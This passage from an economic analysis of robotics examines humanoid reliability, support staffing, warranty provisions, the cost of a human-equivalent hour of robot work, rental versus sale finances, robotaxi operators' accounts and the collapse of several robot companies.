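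Interesting Engineering reports that UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, had built about 1,000 of its Walker S2 robots by late December 2025 and was aiming for a capacity of 5,000 a year in 2026. These figures don't measure how long the robots run between failures. Interesting Engineering also reports that no humanoid maker has published wear data covering several years, because no humanoid has been in continuous service for that long.

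Better evidence could come from BMW soon. Singh's *BMW just put a number on humanoid ROI* reports that BMW announced in June 2026 that Figure's next model, Figure 03, would start sorting parts into the order the line needs them. Interesting Engineering puts the number of robots at about 40. If they all worked ten-hour shifts, they would log as many hours in just over three days as the earlier robots did in the whole trial, so a published count of their failures would be much more informative than the earlier one.

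### The people behind the robots

Robots need human work before they can start operating. Crowe lists a deployment fee of $20,000 for each Digit a customer buys and $25,000 for each one it rents. For 1,000 purchased robots, that comes to $20 million. Some of the work is needed only once per site, so later robots at the same site may be cheaper to install.

At GXO's warehouse, Digit takes totes from other robots and puts them on conveyors, so Agility Robotics had to make its system work with the existing automation. Figure took about four months to put its robots into full service after delivering them to BMW, and it built calibration tools so that the robots would perform alike. Customers may also have to rearrange the floor for safety. Crowe reported in 2024 that Digit did not work with or near people at the GXO site. Humanoids had no safety standards of their own at the time.

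Once robots are working, remote operators may have to help those that get stuck. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help every hour, and an operator can spend 45 minutes of each hour helping. One operator can then support about 22 robots, and a fleet of 1,000 needs 45 operators on duty. If each robot needs those two minutes only once in a ten-hour shift, one operator can support 225 robots, and the fleet needs five operators. If an operator has to steer each robot all the time, the ratio is one to one and the customer saves no labour. Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask how much of a shift a robot completes without remote control, and how many hours it runs between unplanned interventions.

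Better AI can quickly cut the number of remote operators, since a robot that makes fewer mistakes needs less help. This part of the support cost could fall much as the cost of software does. Technicians are harder to cut because they have to work on site. If the 1,000 robots in the worked example were spread across a region, adding two hours of travel to each repair, the company would need 26 technicians on duty instead of 16.

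A fleet also needs fewer spare robots when it is in one place. With 1,000 robots at one site and an average of 16 out of service, about 23 spares would cover the failures more than 95 percent of the time. If the same fleet were split among 100 sites, it would need 100 spares, one for each site. So the cost of supporting each robot can fall as a fleet grows, if the new robots work near the old ones.

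### Why warranty costs are so low

Unitree's accounts include a firm but narrow figure for warranty costs. Under new Chinese accounting rules, the company moved 2.1 million yuan of warranty costs from selling expenses to cost of sales for 2023. This was about 1.3 percent of revenue, and it lowered gross margin from 46.1 to 44.8 percent. At the end of 2025, Unitree had a provision of 22.1 million yuan ($3.2 million) for future claims, again 1.3 percent of the year's revenue. That is equivalent to about 780 yuan ($110) for each of the 28,252 robots it sold in 2025.

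A warranty covers defects that appear within a limited period. It generally doesn't cover normal wear, repairs after it expires, or the customer's own technicians. Unitree bases its warranty provision on its own and its industry's past claims, but most of its robots are too new to have a long history. The year 2025 accounted for 73 percent of the humanoids and four-legged robots it sold from 2023 to 2025.

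Most of Unitree's humanoids also get less wear than a factory robot. Interesting Engineering reports that 70 to 74 percent of those sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions, and only about 9 percent to industry. A laboratory might use a robot for 300 hours a year, compared with 4,800 in the worked example. If repair costs rose in proportion to hours, repairs that cost 1.3 percent of the robot's price in the laboratory would cost 21 percent in the factory.

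That is close to the 18 percent a year that Agility plans to charge, but the match depends on a guess about how much laboratories use their robots. Agility's fee may also include a profit, and part of it pays for software. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes for Digit, the fees add up to $180,000, almost as much as the robot itself.

### What an update can fix

When a company corrects a fault in a language model on its servers, every user gets the correction the next time they ask a question. Servers break down too, and data centres employ technicians to repair them, but software can send users' requests to another machine in the meantime. The hypothetical server used earlier, which produces 5,000 tokens a second, could easily support 10,000 light users. If it broke down once a month, it would need 12 repairs a year to serve all of them, while each robot in the worked example needs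 about nine.

Robot makers can reply that they send out updates too. Sacra's *Agility's RaaS Turns Robots Into Labor* notes that Agility can send new skills to its robots remotely, although it still has to charge and maintain the robots it owns. NVIDIA, which supplies Agility with computing and simulation tools, describes how Agility trains Digit's control software in one simulator and tests it in another to expose its weaknesses. The finished software helps Digit withstand bumps and avoid obstacles, and Agility can copy it to a thousand robots as easily as to ten.

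| Fault | Can an update cure it? |
|---|---|
| The robot stumbles when something bumps it | Yes, with better balance control |
| The robot drops an unfamiliar kind of box | Often, with more training |
| A joint misreads its angle after a knock | Sometimes, by recalibrating the sensor |
| A motor overheats | Only by slowing the robot down or changing how it moves |
| The battery has lost capacity | No, though gentler charging can slow further loss |
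| A cable or gear tooth has broken | No |

Updates could make a big difference to robots that stop mainly because of software. If a robot stops once every 50 hours because of software and once every 500 because of hardware, it stops about every 45 hours overall:

1/(1/50 + 1/500) = 45

An update that prevents 90 percent of the software faults raises this to 250 hours, and preventing all of them raises it to 500. Software updates can raise it further only by reducing wear, which some can do. For example, if a smoother way of walking cut the load on a bearing by 10 percent, the bearing would last about 37 percent longer.

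A faulty part has to be replaced in every robot that has it. Figure dealt with its forearm problem by redesigning the wrist electronics for Figure 03, without the relay board or moving cables, and it is retiring the older model. A company with many thousands of robots at customers' sites might have to recall them instead. If all 28,252 robots that Unitree sold in 2025 needed a $500 repair, technicians would have to open up each one, and the repairs would cost about $14 million, more than four times the company's warranty provision.

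## Depreciation, utilisation and the cost of an hour of robot work

A customer choosing between a robot and a worker has to compare a purchase price and years of upkeep with an hourly wage. Both can be expressed as the cost of a human-equivalent hour, the amount of robot work that produces what one person produces in an hour. A $60,000 robot with half a person's output can supply such an hour for about $18, but that cost can halve or double depending on the robot's speed, working hours and useful life.

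AgiBot has proposed a very similar unit called the Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark, such as an average person (Koetsier, 2026, *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*). Hours under remote control don't count. Ten robots that each work autonomously for 16 hours at half a person's output would score 80.

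### The formula and an example

The cost of a human-equivalent hour is a year's costs divided by a year's useful output:

cost = (capital charge + maintenance + supervision and software + energy) / (scheduled hours × availability × relative output)

Relative output is the robot's output in an hour of work as a share of a person's. The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that would repay the cost of the robot, with interest, over its useful life:

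capital charge = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴸ)

Here *K* is the cost of the robot including integration (the work of fitting it into the customer's operation), *r* is the yearly interest rate and *L* is the useful life in years. The charge includes interest because whoever pays for the robot has to borrow the money or give up another use for it.

Suppose a robot costs $40,000, plus $20,000 for integration, and lasts four years. The interest rate is 10 percent. Each year the owner spends $6,000 on maintenance, $5,000 on supervision and software, and $500 on electricity. The robot is scheduled for 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts, is available for 85 percent of them, and produces half a person's output.

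1. The capital charge is $60,000 × 0.3155, or $18,928 a year. Depreciation alone would be $15,000, and the rest is interest.
2. Adding the other $11,500 brings the yearly cost to $30,428.
3. The robot supplies 4,000 × 0.85 × 0.5, or 1,700 human-equivalent hours.
4. Each of those hours costs $30,428/1,700, or $17.90.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
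|---|---|
| None | $17.90 |
| The robot matches a person's output | $8.95 |
| The robot has a quarter of a person's output | $35.80 |
| The robot lasts two years instead of four | $27.10 |
| The robot works one shift, and the other annual costs halve | $29.03 |
| Integration costs $60,000 instead of $20,000 | $25.32 |
| Electricity is free | $17.60 |

Speed has the largest effect because a faster robot spreads every cost over more work. Doubling a robot's speed saves its owner as much as eliminating maintenance, supervision and power costs and also cutting the cost of purchase and installation by 20 percent.

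### Purchase price and integration

The best-documented real system costs the same as the one in the example. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) taught single robot arms to do three assembly jobs and test hydraulic couplings for industrial companies. An arm with its gripper and controller cost $30,000, and mounts, safety documents and consumables brought the hardware total to about $40,000. They allowed another $20,000 for setup, split equally between about 100 hours of engineering and the tooling, cabling and contingencies.

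Spreading the $60,000 over an assumed 20,000 hours of operation gives $3 an hour. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot takes four hours, costing $12, to do the work a person does in one. The arm and its controller drew 200 watts, so electricity cost about 4 cents an hour, or $800 over the robot's life, which Voigt and Haddadin call negligible.

The $12 figure leaves out interest, maintenance and supervision. If the arm works 4,000 hours a year for five years, interest at 10 percent raises the cost to about $16. Maintenance at 10 percent of the hardware's price raises it to $20, and availability of 85 percent raises it to $23, excluding supervision. The assumed five-year life is also far longer than the tests. The arm failed only once in at least 50 consecutive runs of each job, but 50 runs of the slowest job take about five hours.

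Integration has often cost much more than a third of the total. Emergence's *Robotics’ Missing Piece* (2026), an essay by a venture capital firm, says that months of custom work used to turn a $25,000 arm into a six-figure deployment, so the arm was at most a quarter of the cost. Emergence, an investor in Physical Intelligence, says that systems using that company's models now take days to set up instead of months. AgiBot reports fitting its G2, a wheeled humanoid, into a production line within 36 hours.

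Better AI can therefore reduce *K* without making the robot cheaper. In the example, eliminating the $20,000 integration cost would cut the cost of an hour of work from $17.90 to $14.19. But a customer may have to pay for some integration again when the product changes. For one of Voigt and Haddadin's jobs, assembling grippers for a bottling line, a person had to spend about eight hours guiding the arm through 172 positions. The arm then needed three more hours to learn the steps that involve contact.

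### Maintenance and supervision

Maintaining a service robot typically costs 10 to 20 percent of its purchase price each year, according to an industry estimate reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores robot navigation by its economic cost. Humanoids may cost more to maintain because they need specialist technicians. The $6,000 in the example is 15 percent of the hardware price.

Agility's figures for Digit are at the bottom of that range. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's filing, reports that Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit, or 10 percent of the $150,000 the robot costs to build. Agility plans to charge buyers more than twice as much, $36,000 a year, for the same service.

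*CostNav* bases supervision costs on the average salary of an American fleet administrator, $50,920 a year or about $24.50 an hour. Keeping someone on duty for all 4,000 scheduled hours would cost $98,000. If that person supervises 20 robots, each robot's share is $4,900, which leaves almost nothing for software out of the $5,000 in the example. With only five robots per person, the share rises to $19,600 and a human-equivalent hour costs about $26.

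### Useful life and hours worked

A robot's useful life is still mostly an assumption. Agility uses five years for Digit. Voigt and Haddadin use 20,000 hours, which is five years at 4,000 hours a year but only 2.3 years of nonstop work.

Early robots have worked far fewer hours than these plans require. Figure's trial at BMW logged 1,250 hours in 11 months, or at most about 1,360 hours a year per robot. At that pace and half a person's output, the capital charge in the example would be $28 per human-equivalent hour, before any other cost. Trials involve a lot of testing and waiting, so this is a poor guide to a mature fleet, but a company still has to pay that cost for its first robots.

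Once they are working, robots may be available more than the 85 percent of the time assumed in the example. AgiBot reports that downtime reduced production by less than 4 percent over more than 140 hours of operation. Availability of 96 percent would lower the example's cost to about $16. However, 140 hours is about nine days of double shifts, which is too short for most parts to wear out.

A robot can work all night only if the rest of the factory can run overnight too. Emergence finds that many customers have no maintenance staff overnight and nobody to bring materials to the line. Automating everything else would solve this only if all the machines were very reliable. If ten processes in a row each work 95 percent of the time, and any stoppage stops the line, the line runs only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

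### Robot output compared with a person's

Measured output varies from about a fifth of a person's to nearly all of it.

| Robot and task | Output relative to a person |
|---|---|
| Aitu's prototype humanoid, loading fabric for sewing machines | 20–30 percent |
| Voigt and Haddadin's single arm, four industrial jobs | 25–33 percent |
| AgiBot's G2, inspecting tablet computers | 80–90 percent |

Sewing is hard for robots because fabric is soft and slippery. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it. The 20 to 30 percent figure comes from the head of Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, in 凤凰网's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026). At a public demonstration, its robot took ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to the table. The robot also needs different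 hands for different steps, which adds to its cost.

The figures for AgiBot's robots are much better but hard to interpret. According to Leikeji, AgiBot says eight G2 robots ran for 105 days on a tablet inspection line with a success rate of 99.99 percent. Each cycle took 18 to 20 seconds and output was 310 tablets an hour, but at that speed a robot that handles one tablet per cycle can process at most 200 an hour.

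CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) presents the same difficulty. It reports 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds. Either a robot handles more than one tablet at a time, or the totals combine several robots. This matters for cost because, if it takes two robots to reach 80 to 90 percent of one person's output, each robot produces only 40 to 45 percent as much as a person.

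People also stop to rest, so comparing cycle times can understate a robot's output over a shift. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared a robot with workers who rest for 10 minutes after every 50 minutes of work to comply with Korean law. The robot was slower per cycle, but its projected output overtook theirs after about an hour. For example, a robot working at 90 percent of a person's speed does 54 minutes' worth of human work in an hour, while the person does 50. The paper's projection leaves out the robot's pauses every 12 to 15 minutes while a worker loads or removes parts.

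Slow robots can partly make up for their speed by working longer hours. Voigt and Haddadin's arm took 4 minutes 20 seconds to assemble a gripper, while a skilled worker took 1 minute 5 seconds. If the arm ran for 24 hours, it would produce about three-quarters as much as that worker does in an eight-hour shift. To match the worker's daily output, the factory would need a second arm or a faster one.

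Relative output should count only finished work. *Physical AI* argues that the cost of each success should include failed attempts, and that leaving out human effort overstates how autonomous a robot is. If a robot makes 80 attempts in the time a person completes 100 tasks, and a tenth of the attempts fail, the robot finishes 72 tasks and its relative output is 72 percent. If a worker finishes the failed tasks, the owner must count that worker's time as a supervision cost.

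Experts in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that humanoid robots may not deliver the efficiency gains their backers promise. Even the robot maker AGIBOT (2026) expects robots to surpass human productivity only in selected fields, and not before 2030.

### The forecast of less than $10 an hour

The investment bank William Blair projects that humanoids could cost less than $10 an hour to operate by the early 2030s. It expects larger production volumes to cut the cost of a robot from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000. Its summary of the projection omits the robot's useful life, working hours and speed, all of which strongly affect the hourly cost.

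It also matters whether the projection is per running hour or per human-equivalent hour. The robot in the example runs for 3,400 hours a year and already costs $8.95 per running hour, so a cost of less than $10 on that basis would be no great advance. It costs $17.90 per human-equivalent hour because it takes two hours to do one hour of a person's work.

A cost below $10 per human-equivalent hour is harder to reach. Suppose a robot costs $25,000, the middle of William Blair's range, and the owner spends 15 percent of that on maintenance each year. The other assumptions are the same as in the original example, except where the table gives different values.

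| Case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Full human output | $6.90 |
| Half of human output | $13.79 |
| Half of human output, free integration | $10.08 |
| Full human output, two-year life | $10.35 |
| Full human output, one shift, other annual costs halved | $11.07 |

On these assumptions, the robot must produce about 70 percent of a person's output to bring the cost below $10. The projection is plausible for a robot that works almost as fast as a person, runs two shifts and remains useful for four years, but a cheaper body alone would not be enough to achieve it.

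### Why wages and other machines limit the price

A customer won't normally pay more for a robot than for the labour it replaces. The most a customer will pay for an hour of robot work is roughly

highest price = hourly cost of a worker × relative output

minus whatever the customer spends on supervising and powering the robot. If a worker costs $26 an hour, a robot with half the output is worth at most $13 an hour. Over the 3,400 hours in the example, that is $44,200 a year, however much the robot costs to build.

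Sankar makes this comparison for Digit, which Agility plans to rent out for $8,500 a month. If Digit works one shift, five days a week, that is about $49 an hour. American warehouse labour costs $24 to $28 an hour including benefits or an agency's fee, so Digit becomes competitive at 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts. This assumes that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person does. At half a person's output, it would have to work about 650 hours a month, or nearly 22 hours every day.

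Agility expects its build cost per robot to fall from $150,000 to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year, and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. At a build cost of $30,000, a robot with half a person's output would cost about $16 per human-equivalent hour, down from about $34, and servicing would make up more than half of the lower figure. These estimates use a five-year life, $15,000 for delivery and installation, $15,000 a year for servicing, and the example's interest rate and hours.

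The value of an hour of robot work depends on the country and the job. Emergence puts the full cost of an American manufacturing worker at $46.30 an hour, so a robot with half the output could be worth up to $23 an hour. Voigt and Haddadin find that their arm, at $12 an hour, costs less than an assembly worker in every high-wage country they examined, but comes only close to breaking even in China and Mexico. Robots are cheapest to build in China, but lower wages there also limit how much companies can charge for robot work.

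Some customers may pay more for a robot than they would pay a worker because they can't fill the job. 凤凰网 reports that garment factories are short of young workers, and that the sewing-equipment maker Jack Technology has a deal for 2,000 humanoids. To a factory with an empty workstation, a robot is worth at most the profit on the output the factory would otherwise lose. That can exceed the wage, but a factory with that much to gain could also offer workers more.

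Specialised machines set a second limit. AgiBot acknowledges that traditional automation remains highly effective for fast, standardised work, and says its own robots suit jobs that change more often. Suppose a conventional industrial robot costs $23,000, the average price in 2022 according to Emergence, plus $77,000 for integration. Suppose also that it lasts eight years, costs $5,000 a year to run, and does the work of two people for 95 percent of its 4,000 scheduled hours a year. Each human-equivalent hour then costs about $3, so the customer has no reason to pay $18 an hour for a humanoid.

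The conventional robot's cost advantage shrinks as the work changes more often. If the customer had to repeat the $77,000 of integration every year, the conventional robot would cost about $12 per human-equivalent hour. If the work changed twice a year, the conventional robot would cost about $23, and the humanoid would be cheaper if it could learn each new job for little money. Flexible robots are therefore worth most where production runs are too short to justify a specialised machine.

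### One site at a time

A robot has to be where the work is, so an owner can't easily use robots that are idle at one site to cover busy hours at another. Suppose two warehouses each need 100 robots for half the year and 40 for the other half, and one is busy while the other is quiet. Together they never use more than 140 robots, but they need 200 if each keeps its own.

The owner could move 60 robots back and forth between the two warehouses. At the $15,000 Agility spends to deliver and install each Digit, moving them twice a year would cost $1.8 million a year, more than the $1.1 million annual capital charge on 60 extra robots at $60,000 each. Repeat installations would probably be cheaper, and nearby warehouses could share robots more easily, but each move would still take time. A data centre with enough chips for 140 robots' worth of demand could serve both warehouses without moving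 any hardware.

An hour of a language model's work is also far cheaper than an hour of a robot's, because users share chips. The ten language-model agents in the earlier example, running day and night, cost $64 to $640 a month to serve, or about 1 to 9 cents per agent-hour. An hour of the example robot's work costs 100 to 1,000 times as much. These hours aren't equally valuable, but a language-model company can charge far less than a worker's wage and still keep a high margin, while a robot company's costs are much closer to that wage.

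### Obsolescence

A robot's economic life ends when replacing it becomes cheaper than keeping it, which can happen long before it wears out. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so only future costs matter to this decision. In the example, keeping the robot costs $11,500 a year, or $6.76 per human-equivalent hour.

Suppose a new model costs $30,000 including integration, half as much as the old one, and matches a person's output. With the same running costs and a four-year life, it would cost $6.17 per human-equivalent hour, including the capital charge. The owner would save money by scrapping the old robot, even if it still worked perfectly, unless someone else would pay to use it. If the owner scrapped it after two years, its work would have cost $27.10 an hour instead of $17.90.

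Software updates can have the opposite effect. If an update let the old robot match a person's output, its running cost would fall to $3.38 per human-equivalent hour and the owner would keep it. Old AI chips can usually run new models, but an old robot may lack the hands, sensors or computers that new software needs. Rapid progress in AI therefore extends a robot's life only if the new software runs on the old body, and shortens it otherwise.

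Falling prices also reduce what an owner can get for a used robot. The cost of holding a robot for one year is

yearly cost = *K* × (*r* + *d*)

where *d* is the share of its value that it loses that year. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by about 70 percent in two years, or 45 percent a year. If the $60,000 investment lost value that fast, the first year would cost $33,000 instead of $18,928, and a human-equivalent hour would cost about $26. This probably overstates the loss on any one model, because part of the fall in Unitree's average price came from selling smaller robots.

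Agility may already have retired robots early. In 2025 it wrote down $2.8 million of its property and equipment. These assets are mainly robots at customers' sites, and they were worth $15.9 million at the end of the year. The filing doesn't show which assets lost value, but Sankar suspects that older Digits became obsolete in less than the five years that Agility assumes the new model will last.

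## Selling, renting and the cash needed to grow

A company that sells a robot usually gets its money back within months. If it rents the robot out instead, an arrangement called robots as a service, it collects its money over several years. Renting can earn more from each robot, but a fast-growing rental company keeps running short of cash even if every robot is profitable.

### Selling a robot

A robot maker has to buy parts long before it finishes a robot, and customers may pay before or after delivery. Two ratios in Unitree's prospectus show how long the company holds inventory and how long customers take to pay. Inventory turnover is a year's cost of sales divided by the average value of inventory. Receivables turnover is a year's revenue divided by the average amount that customers owe. Dividing 365 by either ratio gives the average time in days.

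| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory turnover | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.64 |
| Days in stock | 326 | 239 | 138 |
| Receivables turnover | 16.83 | 23.75 | 40.50 |
| Days customers take to pay | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Cash from operations | 4.9 million yuan | 192.4 million yuan | 670.0 million yuan |

At the end of 2025, raw materials made up 32 percent of the value of Unitree's inventory and unfinished products 43 percent. Finished products and goods on their way to customers made up about 10 percent each. If the 138 days divide in the same proportions, parts wait about 44 days, production takes about 60, and the finished robot spends about 14 days in the warehouse and another 14 in delivery.

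Unitree doesn't pay for the parts on the first day. Its average debt to suppliers in 2025 was equal to about 91 days of its cost of sales, so it had to fund a robot for only part of the time:

cash cycle = days in stock + days customers take to pay − days taken to pay suppliers = 138 + 9 − 91 = 56 days

The average humanoid cost Unitree about $8,800 to make, and would tie up that much of the company's own money for roughly eight weeks if customers paid nothing in advance. Most pay some or all of the price in advance, so the actual amount is lower. At the end of 2025 Unitree owed its suppliers 245 million yuan and held 137 million yuan of customers' advance payments. Together these exceeded the value of its inventory, 368 million yuan. Two years earlier they had covered only a little more than half of its inventory.

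Including what customers owed and what it had paid suppliers in advance, Unitree had about 75 million yuan ($11 million) of its own money in this cycle, or 4.4 percent of the year's revenue. On the same terms, doubling its revenue would take another 75 million yuan, about a ninth of the cash its operations produced in 2025. Unitree also needs little machinery, because people do most of the assembly in rented factories and outside firms make many of the custom parts. Its machines had a book value of 11 million yuan ($1.6 million).

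In its Shanghai IPO in August 2026, Unitree offered 40.4 million shares at 150.80 yuan each, worth about 6.1 billion yuan in total. *Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion* (An and Huang, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend 2 billion yuan on research into AI models, but only 624 million on a factory.

Other robot makers wait much longer for their money. UBTech, which sells partly to governments and state-owned companies, had a receivables turnover of 1.27 in 2025, so its customers took about 287 days to pay. If Unitree's customers had paid as slowly, they would have owed it an average of 1.3 billion yuan, twice the cash its operations produced that year.

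Credit from suppliers also becomes a burden when sales fall, because the company still has to pay for parts it ordered earlier and may be left with inventory it cannot sell. Unitree had written down its inventory by 25 million yuan, or 6 percent, by the end of 2025. It warns in its prospectus that weaker short-term demand, including from robot rental companies, could lead to price competition among manufacturers.

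### Renting out a robot

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to build and brings in $12,000 a year in rent after running costs. The supplier recovers the build cost in 2.5 years. If the robot lasts five years, it brings in $60,000, twice what it cost to build.

Suppose the supplier has 1,000 of these robots and doubles its fleet every year, adding new ones at a steady pace. In the first year it builds 1,000 robots for $30 million. It has 1,500 robots on average, which bring in $18 million, so it needs $12 million from investors or lenders.

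| Year | Fleet | Cost of new robots | Net rent | Outside cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 2,000 | $30 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| 2 | 2,000 to 4,000 | $60 million | $36 million | $24 million |
| 3 | 4,000 to 8,000 | $120 million | $72 million | $48 million |

The company has raised $84 million after three years, and the amount it needs doubles each year even though its robots aren't losing money. If it stopped growing at 8,000 robots, they would bring in $96 million over the next year, enough to repay everything it had raised, leaving aside interest and replacements.

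A simple formula gives the fastest growth the company can pay for itself. Let *K* be the cost of a robot, *m* its net rent per year, *N* the number of robots at the start of the year and *g* the growth rate. New robots cost *gNK*. The average fleet is *N*(1 + *g*/2), so rent brings in *mN*(1 + *g*/2). Setting the two equal gives

*g* = *m* / (*K* − *m*/2) = 12,000 / (30,000 − 6,000) = 50 percent

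If this company grows faster than 50 percent a year, it needs outside cash however long it has been in business. The real limit is lower because robots wear out and some new ones only replace old ones. If each robot lasts five years, a steadily growing fleet can finance growth of up to about 38 percent a year.

The limit depends heavily on the cost of the robot and how much of the year it is rented out. The table again leaves out replacements. For the second row, it assumes that the $12,000 is $18,000 in rent minus $6,000 in running costs, which the supplier pays even when the robot is idle.

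| Case | Payback | Fastest self-financed growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 years | 50 percent |
| Customers rent the robot for 80 percent of the year | 3.6 years | 33 percent |
| The robot costs $60,000 | 5 years | 22 percent |
| The robot costs $18,000 | 1.5 years | 100 percent |

A cheaper robot therefore raises a rental company's profit and lets it grow faster on its own money. The company can also borrow to cover the cash shortage. At 10 percent interest, a $30,000 loan takes three years to repay at $12,000 a year, and the lender has to believe that customers will keep renting the robot for that long.

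Agility Robotics plans both to sell Digit and to rent it out, so selling and renting can be compared for the same robot. The comparison uses the earlier costs of $150,000 to build the robot, $15,000 to deliver and install it, and $15,000 a year to service it.

- **Sale:** The customer pays $220,000 at the start, including the deployment fee, and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility is $55,000 ahead immediately and $160,000 ahead after five years.
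- **Rental:** The customer pays $25,000 at the start and $8,500 a month. Agility is $140,000 behind at first, breaks even after about 19 months, and is $295,000 ahead after five years.

Agility would earn much more by renting Digit out for its whole five-year life than by selling it, but it would risk customers returning the robot early. If a customer left after a year, Agility would be $53,000 short and would have to find another customer for the used robot. Each robot would have to stay on hire for about three and a half years to earn as much as a sale. These figures leave out interest, which favours a sale because the money comes sooner.

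### Robotaxis

The largest fleets of robots that companies rent out are driverless taxis, or robotaxis, which passengers hire by the trip. Three leading operators are Waymo, China's Pony.ai, and Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu. None has published accounts showing that its robotaxi business makes a profit after research and overheads.

Alphabet owns Waymo and includes it in a division called Other Bets, along with several smaller ventures. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, or about $5.50 for each dollar of revenue. Over a year, its revenue grew by 8 percent, or about $28 million, while its loss grew by $620 million. Results from the other ventures may hide faster growth at Waymo, which was providing more than 400,000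 rides a week in February. Alphabet doesn't publish what a Waymo vehicle costs or how much revenue it earns.

Pony.ai (小马智行) reports total revenue of $44.6 million for the third quarter of 2026, about 40 percent of it from robotaxis, and a fleet of 2,768 vehicles in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That is around $6,400 of robotaxi revenue per vehicle for the quarter, or $26,000 a year. Fares bring in less than this because robotaxi revenue also includes sales of vehicles to partners, as 杨 explains in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (2026).

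Pony.ai's costs per vehicle are falling. An analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), reports that the parts for the company's seventh-generation driving equipment cost 70 percent less than before. Insurance for each vehicle fell by 19 percent when the company renewed its policies, to about 40 percent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. Huxiu also reports that a vehicle now earns more than it costs to run in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but that the surplus doesn't yet cover central research or expansion into new cities.

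Pony.ai as a whole is still far from breaking even. Its gross profit was 53.1 million yuan ($7.9 million), or about 18 percent of revenue. Operating expenses were $76.6 million, leaving an operating loss of $68.7 million. At the same gross margin, the company would need nearly ten times as much revenue to cover those expenses. However, they grew only 3 percent over a year in which revenue rose 75 percent. The net loss was much larger, at 914 million yuan, but 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to changes in the value of financial investments, which used no cash.

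Baidu does not report Apollo Go's revenue or profit separately. Apollo Go's vehicles drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, and it was operating in 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. If passengers had paid an average of 3 yuan for each of those kilometres, its revenue would have been about 100 million yuan. Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure brought in about 80 times that amount, 8.2 billion yuan, in the same quarter. Baidu said in 2024 that its sixth-generation robotaxi cost 204,600 yuan, or a little under $30,000.

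Robotaxi operators fund their fleets in different ways. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October, its first debt. Pony.ai is asking partners to buy many of its vehicles. It supplies the driving system in return for a share of the revenue or a licence fee, while a ride-hailing company such as Uber finds the passengers and a local firm maintains the fleet.

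Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 vehicles. If each cost $40,000, Pony.ai would avoid spending $160 million, more than twice its operating expenses for the quarter. Whoever buys the vehicles must earn that money back from fares. If the vehicles attract too few passengers, partners may not order more or renew their licences, so a shortage of customers would affect Pony.ai later than it would affect an owner.

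### Companies that ran out of money

K-Scale Labs, a Californian startup, took advance orders for a humanoid priced at about $9,000 but couldn't raise enough money to manufacture it in volume. It closed in November 2025 and refunded its customers. Deposits help a company that already has a factory, suppliers and a working design, as Unitree does, but a new company has to pay for tools and parts and correct its first mistakes before it can deliver anything.

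iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 even though it had sold more than 50 million robots. Chinese rivals had forced it to cut prices, and American tariffs had raised the cost of the robots it imported from Vietnam. It had also borrowed $200 million in 2023 to keep operating until Amazon completed a planned takeover. Amazon abandoned the takeover in January 2024 after European regulators objected, and iRobot was left with the debt. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, later bought the loan and took over iRobot through the bankruptcy. Unitree's suppliers finance much of its inventory, and they could gain similar power over the company if its sales weaken.

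Embodied sold a children's companion robot called Moxie for about $800. Moxie relied on language models running on remote servers to hold a conversation, so the company had to keep paying for each robot as long as a child used it. The immediate cause of Embodied's closure in December 2024 was its main investor's withdrawal from a funding round, but the running costs had made the company more dependent on that funding. Because Moxie needed the servers, the closure also threatened to disable robots that families had already paid for.

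If a company has $200 left from a sale after building and delivering the robot, and the servers that support it cost $5 a month, the money lasts 40 months. While sales are growing, new customers' payments can cover the servers for earlier customers. If sales slowed, the servers for 50,000 robots would still cost $3 million a year.

This problem has become easier to solve. At the 36 cents a month estimated earlier for a light user of a language model, $200 would cover decades of use, though long spoken conversations cost more than a few typed questions. A company can also charge a subscription or run a smaller model on the robot.

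### Capital for AI data centres

Language-model companies need far more capital than robot companies. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and Hong reports that most of it went on servers, data centres and other equipment for AI. That quarter's spending would build 1.7 million of the $30,000 robots in the rental example. Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

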